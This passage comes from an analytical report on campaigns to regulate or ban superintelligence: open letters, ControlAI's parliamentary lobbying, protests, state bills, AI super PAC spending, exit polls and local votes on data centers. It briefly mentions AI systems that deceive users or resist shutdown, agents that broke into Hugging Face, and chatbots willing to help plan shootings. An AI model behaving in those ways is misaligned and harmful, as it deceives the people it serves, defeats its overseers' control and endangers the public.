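| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio | No leading company paused |
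| May 2023 | That the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton | Politicians and campaigners quoted it |
| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support | Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Mike Mullen, Hinton | Lawmakers in Britain and the United States introduced bills for a ban in September 2026 |

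The March 2023 letter's success is the easiest to judge because its signatories specified who should do what and for how long. They also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused, but no government did. Musk, who signed the letter, had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

The May 2023 statement proposed no policy, which is probably why the heads of the companies could sign it. It has also been the most useful to other campaigners. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI and Ethics* that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its warning in a speech to the European Parliament that September. British campaigners still begin their pitch to politicians by citing the company heads who signed.

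The October 2025 letter drew on a wider group. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the Labour peer Lord Hunt lists Nobel laureates, policymakers and faith leaders among its backers. One of its conditions, public support, would give non-specialists something close to a veto. But the signatories didn't say how anyone would measure public support, and American support for a stop has ranged from 30 to 48 percent depending on the options pollsters offered.

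People in the industry also signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026, and by September Amodei and Altman were both talking about "pacing". Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, the British group that campaigns for a ban, objects in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that approaching superintelligence more slowly does nothing about the danger of reaching it.

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in the most advanced work until a new federal department had written safety rules. A safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed the bill by name, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Employees who do this while still working for an AI company take a bigger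 risk than celebrities who sign a letter.

### How a citizen reaches a lawmaker

A person without political contacts has several ways to reach a lawmaker, and they take increasing amounts of work:

1. Answer a consultation. Governments often invite written comments before they settle a policy, and anyone can send one. The White House received more than 10,000 on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, including OpenAI's. Officials have to summarize them, so a comment with a new fact or a usable piece of wording has a better chance than one more expression of worry.
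2. Write to a representative. A member of staff will usually read the letter first and note the subject. Numbers matter, and so does living in the district.
3. Ask for a meeting. In a briefing, the visitor explains the problem, answers questions and requests something specific.
4. Testify. Committees of the US Congress invite their witnesses, while members of the public can sign up to speak at New York City Council hearings. At the council's hearing on AI risk in October 2026, the witnesses included people from the companies and recently departed employees.
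5. Supply a draft. Legislators have few staff, and a campaign that arrives with a finished amendment saves them weeks of work.

Each step favors people who do this full time. ControlAI's work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), but the witnesses listed in the report are campaigners and researchers who already worked on AI risk. A worried teacher or truck driver is much more likely to get no further than the second step.

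In July 2026 researchers told British MPs that the UK couldn't count on access to the most advanced AI, and a House of Commons committee published much the same conclusion the next day, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The committee must have finished its report before that briefing, although the researchers may have reached some of its members earlier.

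### ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament

ControlAI has made the best-documented attempt to use these steps. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez writes that she and her colleagues started with no contacts in Parliament. They asked politicians to support a four-sentence statement that cites the experts who called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, asserts that superintelligence would compromise national security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

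Several MPs and staffers told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange. Many politicians were surprised to hear that nobody had programmed AI systems to deceive their users or resist being shut down.

One of them interrupted García Martínez halfway through to ask what they could do, since it was possible to go home "very aware" and still not know. She now brings up the next step earlier in the conversation. She also advises campaigners to decide in advance which parts of a policy they could give up.

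#### Meetings, emails and signatures

According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 125 politicians had signed by May 5, 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff members did the outreach, in more than 160 meetings. Nearly half of the politicians they met who weren't already supporters signed.

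Emails did much less. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 of them, which directly produced an estimated five to ten signatures:

10,000 emails ÷ 5 to 10 signatures = 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature

The comparison slightly understates the value of emails, which cost the campaign almost nothing and may make an MP more willing to take a meeting. Still, it gives a realistic idea of what one constituent's letter is likely to achieve.

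The assessment calls ControlAI's campaign among the fastest in recent British politics and concludes that donors should give ControlAI more money. It discloses that it was written by members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI. Its own figures show that an earlier campaign, the People's Pledge, signed up MPs faster. In 2011 the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, while ControlAI got about 46 in 16 months, or roughly 35 a year. But the People's Pledge had well-connected leaders and a cause that most voters already supported, whereas hardly any MPs had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI began.

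The campaign gained signatures more slowly after December 2025, although García Martínez wrote early in 2026 that the message was spreading faster and faster. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reported that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by that December, so the campaign added at most 25 or so in the next five months, after gaining about 100 in its first year. By then it may have been putting more effort into its existing supporters, many of whom had started to speak in debates and write articles.

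The signatories also hold quite different opinions. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI industry. Others want superintelligence banned, which the statement doesn't mention. In September 2026, ControlAI published a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban. Just over 70 MPs and peers signed it, fewer than the 93 at Westminster who had supported the milder statement, even though the letter came out in the week Jacob Coxon resigned.

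#### What Parliament did

Parliament has given the campaign plenty of its time:

- January 2026: peers raised superintelligence in two debates. Lord Hunt opened the one on an international moratorium by thanking ControlAI for its support, as the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026) shows.
- March 2026: the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs supported it and that data center operators could challenge a shutdown in the High Court.
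- Early September 2026: the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the Lords.
- September 8, 2026: Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

ControlAI wrote the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says the group had earlier presented a full draft to the prime minister's office. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralize or get around the human authorities. Breaking the ban could lead to large fines or prison, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, and ministers would have to seek a worldwide ban.

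The definition avoids an argument about what intelligence is, but it would be hard to apply before a company trains a system, because nobody knows yet what the system will be able to do. The Sanders-Casar bill has a similar definition but adds a computing threshold. Its pause would cover any system trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). A regulator can check whether a system exceeds that threshold, but the threshold would also cover many systems that nobody thinks are superintelligent.

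Sobel introduced his bill on the day Coxon announced his resignation, but Coxon's warning can't have prompted it, because Sobel had already written in PoliticsHome that he would table one in September. The campaign had the text and a sponsor ready when the issue drew public attention, and such preparation may be the most useful thing a small group can do.

The bill was never likely to become law. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP without a government post make a short speech in favour of a new law (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Such bills mostly serve to raise awareness and put pressure on ministers. Without government support, this one was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, due on November 13, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

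#### What the government did

Ministers rejected the ban and the emergency power. On September 11 a spokesperson said that Britain couldn't simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home wouldn't stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). Miotti answers that the power would help if attackers were using British data centers, or if somebody was building superintelligence in Britain. The second case is plausible because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the company could train its models in another country.

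The government then made a small concession. On October 19 it proposed its own amendment to the cybersecurity bill, to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes what seems to be the same clause, which would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A major vote on the bill was due on November 24, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026).

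ControlAI's supporters had spent seven months asking for stronger powers in that bill, so they may have influenced the amendment. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the government may have acted because of that instead. Neither report of the amendment mentions the campaign. Burnham also gave his AI minister a seat at the cabinet table, which Berger called significant, but again there is no evidence that the campaign was responsible.

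Baroness Kidron, a ControlAI supporter who campaigns for online safety, has had more success with a narrower cause. She persuaded the Lords to vote to make it a crime to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or that nobody has assessed for the risk. De Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* that peers backed her by 203 votes to 148 despite government opposition. Kidron could cite a new test in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan shootings. The Commons can overturn the vote, but the campaign against superintelligence hasn't yet won one like it.

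#### Beyond Britain

ControlAI says on its website, *Superintelligent AI*, that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, and that more than 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign. Miotti has also shared a draft bill with congressional offices in both American parties. The Sanders-Casar bill isn't simply a copy of his draft, because it includes a general pause on advanced systems, while his would leave most AI development alone. In November 2026 the House and Senate versions of the Sanders-Casar bill were still in committee.

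### Protests and hunger strikes

Protesters, unlike lobbyists, don't need a lawmaker to agree to see them. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, holds legal demonstrations. Stop AI, a smaller Californian group, has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and the police have arrested several of its members.

Protests seem to work best when they make a narrow complaint that people can check. In June 2025, PauseAI members gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office because Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing details of the model's safety tests. They considered this a broken promise. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter from the group making the same complaint. Most of them probably would not have signed a demand to stop building AI.

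In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked only that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies agreed to stop too.

The strikers went home without getting what they had asked for. In January 2026, however, Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in, according to Hunt, which is close to what Trazzi had requested. Campaigners can now hold him to that statement, though it commits him to little until others make a similar promise. There is no evidence that the strike influenced him.

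### Parents and religious leaders

Some of the most effective witnesses have had no technical knowledge. In September 2025 Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia, whose teenage sons had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers on the morning of the hearing. Six weeks later two senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors. Both parents were also suing, so the companies faced legal as well as political pressure.

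Raine and Garcia could describe what had happened to their own children, which lobbyists could not easily dispute. Nobody can testify about superintelligence from personal experience, which may be one reason lawmakers who take the subject seriously have mostly heard about it from professionals.

Religious leaders have a different kind of authority, and their audiences often distrust both technology companies and progressive politicians. Pope Leo XIV told his cardinals in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because of AI, which he compared to the industrial revolution that Leo XIII faced. He spoke of dignity, justice and work rather than extinction. The same month, two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump supporting powerful AI tools but opposing autonomous machines that nobody knows how to control. Trump was still resisting calls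 for stronger oversight in September 2026.

### California's safety bills

In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill by helping to write it and find votes for it. The sponsors of SB 1047, the state's 2024 AI safety bill, included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety and Encode, a youth organization that Sneha Revanur founded in high school.

The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut these models down and to test whether they could cause catastrophic harm, and the state could have sued over disasters. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. He vetoed it on September 29, 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

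Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, which became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, used their work in a new one, SB 53, which Encode again sponsored. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and bars them from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

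The sponsors deserve considerable credit for this law because they kept working on the issue after a defeat. But the law left out the liability and shutdown requirements that the companies had fought hardest. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it. In both states, outsiders got companies to disclose more but did not gain the power to stop them from building anything.

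### The attempt to bar state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a provision to a huge tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill by one vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene then admitted that she hadn't known about the provision and said she would have voted against the bill if she had.

The Senate was slower, which gave opponents time to organize. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected, and child-safety groups and musicians campaigned against the measure. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee had a law against AI imitations of artists' voices, agreed on a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the measure's main champion. She withdrew her support after many of the same groups complained.

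On July 1 the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. Even so, this may be the clearest victory that outsiders have won over the AI industry in Congress. Campaigners against existential risk played a part, but the governors and attorneys general had much more influence. They had state laws to defend, and Republican senators couldn't easily dismiss governors from their own party.

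The measure's defeat in Congress didn't settle the matter. Supporters tried and failed to attach a similar provision to the annual defense bill that December, and Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Whether the campaigners are an elite

Critics accept that some of these campaigns work but see their success as a problem. Bareis and colleagues argue that fear of existential risk is already shaping policy decisions, and they cite critics who see that fear as a distraction from present harms.

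The paper makes its claim about policy in the introduction and doesn't test it. Its research is a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk, which found many bold statements with little support. The examples it gives of political influence vary in quality. Von der Leyen did repeat the warning, but in a speech rather than a law. SB 1047 is a better example of advocates drafting policy, though Newsom vetoed it. The paper also counts the investor Marc Andreessen among those who moved existential risk to the center of American policy, yet his firm paid for a website attacking SB 1047.

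Advocates have probably influenced what officials discuss, and they helped to write California's SB 53. It is harder to show that this pushed other problems aside. Newsom signed SB 53 and a separate law on companion chatbots within about two weeks in 2025, so California's legislature, at least, could deal with both.

The other criticism, which has some merit, is that a small, well-funded network is speaking for a public that never chose it. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also funds AI safety groups, was paying for a program that placed AI fellows in congressional offices. In Britain, about half of ControlAI's supporters at Westminster are unelected peers. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* notes that Miotti came to the campaign from Conjecture, an AI safety company.

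Campaigners reply that the other side has far more money and access. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. lgonza found at least 530 AI-related meetings between British ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, ministers met almost nine industry representatives for every person from outside the industry. Ministers were clearly hearing from the industry's side much more often, though many of those meetings may have been about investment or public services.

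This is a good reply to the charge that safety campaigners dominate policy. It doesn't show that the campaigners represent the public, because two small groups of professionals can both be unrepresentative. In American polls, the campaigners' general caution has more support than their demand for a ban, and politicians' signatures don't show what their voters think.

The number of people who take part is better evidence, and so far it is fairly small. ControlAI has about 50,000 British subscribers, so its 10,000 emails came from at most a fifth of them. When Friends of the Earth campaigned for a climate law in 2005, around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and the government announced a bill 18 months after the campaign began.

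## Voting and local decisions on data centers

On November 3, 2026, Democrats took both houses of Congress, and local voters restricted data centers almost everywhere they had the chance. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) presents these results as voters fighting back against "tech oligarchs". Lundry, who built an online tracker for the local votes, writes in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) that the election was about the cost of living and that data centers were the part of it people could see. Neither explanation has much to do with superintelligence, and there is little evidence that voters meant to slow the race.

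### Who funds the AI super PACs

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It can't give money directly to candidates, so it mostly buys advertisements for or against them. Federal law caps a direct donation to a candidate at a few thousand dollars, but a billionaire can give a super PAC $25 million.

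Two networks dominated AI-related campaign spending, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Leading the Future's biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who each gave $25 million, and Greg Brockman, who is OpenAI's president, together with his wife.

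Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that none of the money goes toward elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because funding a group's other work can free up more of its remaining money for campaigning.

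Much of the money on both sides therefore came from people with a stake in building AI. Voters who saw advertisements for or against stricter rules were often hearing from different groups of insiders.

### Why win rates mislead

Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won, according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Two of its other races were still uncalled when those figures came out. One was the Senate race in Mississippi, where only dozens of votes separated the candidates the next morning, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026).

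Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, attributes $79 million of spending in House and Senate races to AI super PACs, which is less than the networks' totals. Some of the difference is probably spending on state races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's race for governor. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, nearly four times as much as the two networks combined.

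Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races and Public First 59 percent, but a win rate means little unless we know how many of the candidates would have won anyway:

effect on results = actual wins − wins expected without the money

Suppose that 42 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates were running in safe seats, where each had a 95 percent chance, and the other six had even chances:

(42 × 0.95) + (6 × 0.5) = 42.9 expected wins

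With those odds, a network whose advertisements changed nobody's vote would still average about 43 wins. The numbers are invented, but Leading the Future did spend mostly on safe seats in the general election. Sledge compared federal spending records with independent race ratings and found that, by late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

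White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked only at competitive races. News organizations had called twelve of them by the next morning, and the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine. The super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side, though her chart implies about $18 million for the winners.

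That is a much worse record than 41 out of 48, but most of the losing money came from the crypto industry, which spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race that Sherrod Brown won. The AI money in White's list of losses totals about $7 million across six races. More than half of it went to Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in South Carolina to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

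White's count also groups rivals together. For example, Public First spent $600,000 against a Colorado Republican, who lost to Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who had helped write the state's AI law. This counts as a win for the crypto and AI side, although Leading the Future presumably didn't welcome it.

Much of the networks' own money went into primaries, where its effect is even harder to judge. Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina keep her nomination. NDTV Profit reported that she won narrowly, while Miller and colleagues wrote that she "sailed" to victory. The money is much more likely to have decided the race if it was close.

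White thinks super PACs support candidates who will win anyway partly to buy or reward loyalty and partly to improve their win rate. Friendly lawmakers are especially useful to a group that wants to stop legislation, since a bill has to pass both houses and avoid a veto. But financial support doesn't guarantee loyalty. Florida's governor-elect, Byron Donalds, came out in favor of state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose, after the network had paid for his advertisements.

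### The Alex Bores primary

The most expensive fight over AI this year was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblymember who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

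Sledge's figures for the race are slightly lower, at $21.3 million for the two networks together. That is 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries.

Miller and colleagues describe Bores as "buried by Big Tech's coffers" but don't mention that the Anthropic-backed network spent nearly twice as much for him as its rival spent against him. He may still have lost because of the attacks, since negative advertisements could have worked better than positive ones, but the spending totals can't show whether they did. The winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat wasn't a vote against regulation.

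The backlash after the primary seems to have hurt Leading the Future more than the result helped it. OpenAI employees objected strongly, and Brockman, who had given $25 million earlier in the year, dropped a plan to give another $25 million. In October, Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. As in the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, the company's staff may have had more influence than the general public.

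Leading the Future may have hoped the attacks would also discourage other state legislators from writing AI laws. If so, it suffered a setback in November, when Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, both won House seats.

### What the exit polls asked

Exit pollsters interview people who have just voted, and reach early voters by phone or online. In the polls of November 2026, how much AI seemed to matter varied greatly with the question asked. Most figures in this table come from Lundry, and the CNN figures come from Blaze Media's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). OpenAI paid for TrueDot's survey, which took place a few days before the election.

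| Poll | What voters answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News | How big a factor AI and data centers were in their vote for Congress | Crucial 23%, major 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | Whether AI data centers were "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot, first half of sample | How much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote | "A lot" or "some" 57% |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Whether those positions influenced their vote at all, and then how much | Influenced 33% |
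| TrueDot | Their most important issue, out of 15 | Data centers 3% |
| CNN | Their top issue | Economy 39%, democracy 32%, immigration 14%, health care 8%, foreign policy 4%, crime 3% |

OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but TrueDot's survey also contains the best evidence on how much the wording matters. The firm randomly split its 1,952 registered voters between two wordings, and the halves' answers differed by 24 points, more than five times what chance would normally produce. Many people will give something some credit when asked how much it influenced them, but would say no if that were the first option they heard.

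NBC asked how much the issue mattered, so its 56 percent figure probably overstates the share of voters whose choice depended on it. In the same poll, 90 percent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement. The percentages for CNN's six answers add up to 100, so AI apparently wasn't an option, and the result doesn't show how many people would have chosen it.

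NBC also combined AI and data centers in one question, so a voter who feared losing a job to AI and a voter who feared losing well water would have given the same answer. Trish, a political scientist who otherwise urges care with exit polls, reports the 56 percent as a figure for data centers alone in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (2026).

#### Trump, prices and electricity

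General dissatisfaction with the governing party explains the national result better than AI does. Of the people who voted in House races, 43 percent said they were voting to oppose President Trump and 16 percent to support him, according to The Pulse of NH's *ABC News Voter Polls explain how Democrats won the US House*. Three-quarters rated the economy negatively. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump".

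Democrats who campaigned against data centers did well, but so did Democrats in general. Brown ran advertisements calling the Republican Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and beat him by about five points. The issue could have mattered in a race that close, but Brown was also running against the party of a very unpopular president.

Republican voters are a useful test because the two motives conflicted for them. In the CBS exit poll, 62 percent of them opposed a data center in their own community. Most still voted for Republican candidates, as CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) points out.

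The best evidence that data centers won votes for Democrats is an August survey of 1,000 adults, which its researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Opponents of data centers preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48 to 25 percent, and some link remained after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. But they don't mention adjusting for approval of Trump, who had loudly promoted data centers. Some people may have turned against data centers because they disliked him, in which case data centers didn't change their votes.

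Worry about electricity prices doesn't automatically help Democrats. In New Jersey's 2025 election for governor, about six in ten voters called electricity costs a major problem. CBS News (2025) reported that the Republican, Jack Ciattarelli, won these voters, while Good Morning America (2025) reported that they split about evenly. The Democrat, Mikie Sherrill, won the election. The outgoing governor was also a Democrat, so voters with high bills may have been less inclined to support the party in charge.

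### Data centers and fear of superintelligence

People oppose data centers for many reasons, and few mention AI itself. In the August survey, people explained their opposition in their own words. Twenty-eight percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, 13 percent distrust of AI or its industry, and 10 percent utility costs. In TrueDot's survey, higher electricity bills came first at 23 percent, followed by AI harms and strain on the grid at 15 percent each, and water use at 13 percent.

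Lundry concludes from TrueDot's figures that the local votes were mainly about bills. That is less certain than he suggests, because people mentioned bills much less often in another survey, where they had to think of a reason themselves. In both surveys, roughly one person in seven named AI. Those people may have been thinking of jobs or deepfakes, so the share worried about superintelligence is probably smaller.

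People can also support AI development but oppose a data center nearby. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which nearly 55 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27 percent favored a pause. Only 29 percent would support a data center within 10 miles of their home. Moving a data center to another state, however, does not address the concerns of people who fear that AI could cause human extinction.

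Many people are more opposed to data centers closer to home. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split evenly on data centers nationally, at 40 percent each, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. Many voters also object to data centers on national grounds. The *National Pre-election Study* (2026) asked 3,915 likely voters in late October whether building new data centers was "good or bad for the country", and 52 percent said bad and 26 percent said good.

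In the CBS exit poll, people who thought AI would do more harm than good tended to oppose a local data center, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Georgia's Democratic senator, Jon Ossoff, said in his victory speech that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that their own creations could cause extinction. He won by 18 points, but no exit poll measured how many of his voters had extinction in mind.

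### How residents can block a data center

A company that wants to build a data center usually needs a city council or county board to zone the land and a utility to agree to supply the power. State regulators typically oversee what the utility charges. The company may also want a tax break. Residents can speak at hearings, sue, vote out the officials or, in some places, petition for a referendum. At one meeting in New Jersey, shown in PBS News' *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, a woman told officials to end a project, resign or face legal action.

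In February 2026, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers. Opponents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings to a referendum in November. The developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, but the vote went ahead, and about 80 percent of voters chose to overturn each rezoning.

Residents with no technical training overruled their own council, though their petition may have done more than the vote to stop the project. Nine months of uncertainty about zoning gives a developer a good reason to look elsewhere, but the deal could also have failed over money or power.

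Wilmington's four votes were among 47 local measures in ten states that Lundry tracked, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. Other counts are lower, with Stan reporting 40 out of 41. Support depended on what was on the ballot:

- In ten advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers, the restrictive side averaged 81 percent.
- In six votes on a specific project, it averaged 79 percent.
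- In 14 bans on data centers above a certain size or power, most of them set at 25 megawatts, it averaged 71 percent.
- In five votes on procedures that didn't mention data centers, it averaged 51 percent.

The only defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of around 800 people, where about 75 percent of voters rejected a procedural rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. A data center was already under way, and local leaders argued that restrictions would cost the town revenue, according to Trish. The result suggests that some communities will accept a data center if they expect to gain from it.

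The voters in these landslides aren't a representative sample of Americans. Residents often get a measure onto the ballot because they already object to a project, and places with no dispute have nothing to vote on. About 260,000 people voted on the 47 measures, compared with more than four million in Ohio's Senate race.

#### Whether local votes slow frontier AI

A town that rejects a data center probably changes only where it gets built. Suppose a company plans ten sites of equal size and loses one. Until it replaces that site, it has 90 percent of the computing power it wanted, and it can give its most advanced model priority over less urgent work. Many data centers also aren't used to train frontier models.

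Refusals could affect the pace of the race if they spread to whole states, because a company with half of its planned sites in one state couldn't easily replace them all. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) reported in August that local opposition had already disrupted the plans of the world's richest companies. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers then won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where much of the construction is taking place, according to *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa had promised to halt approvals of new data centers. Doing so could matter much more than Wilmington's vote.

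Even then, companies could build in other states or abroad. Days after the election, Trump threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers overseas, so he apparently thought they might. Any slowdown would also take time to appear, because companies train today's models in existing data centers. The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the autumn were over safety and security, and local opposition doesn't seem to have caused them.

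### What the new Congress has promised

The new Congress doesn't meet until January 3, 2027, so in early December its members could only make promises. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, wants the Democratic majority to make protecting people's jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Foushee promised to regulate chatbots and to demand federal transparency and technical standards. Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would face a large number of subpoenas.

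Not all the winners want strict rules. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who had nearly $600,000 in support from Leading the Future, stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, said that AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids", and called for federal guardrails.

Passing a law will be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out. The morning after the election, ABC News had Democrats winning 54 seats and Republicans 44, with two undecided, so Democrats would need between four and six Republican votes. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.

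Markey's threat is easier to carry out because a congressional committee can usually issue a subpoena by majority vote, without the other party's support or the president's signature. The first thing the public gets from the election may therefore be internal documents and sworn testimony from the AI companies.

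## Citizens' assemblies and other organized public input

A citizens' assembly lets a small group of people question experts and propose policies, while a ballot measure on a data center only lets residents approve or reject it. Organizers choose the assembly's members by lottery so that they roughly mirror the population, and the members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Governments, universities and AI companies have all tried this or something like it. None of the exercises described here asked people whether anyone should build superintelligence, so they show more about how the method works than about what the public would decide on that question.

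### How an assembly works

Snohomish County, just north of Seattle, held an assembly in spring 2026 on how its own government should use AI. Journalists helped to bring it about. The radio station KNKX and the broadcaster Cascade PBS had reported that city employees in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and even draft policy. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), county councilmember Nate Nehring called it the most interesting story he had read in several years. He sponsored a resolution supporting the assembly, which went as follows:

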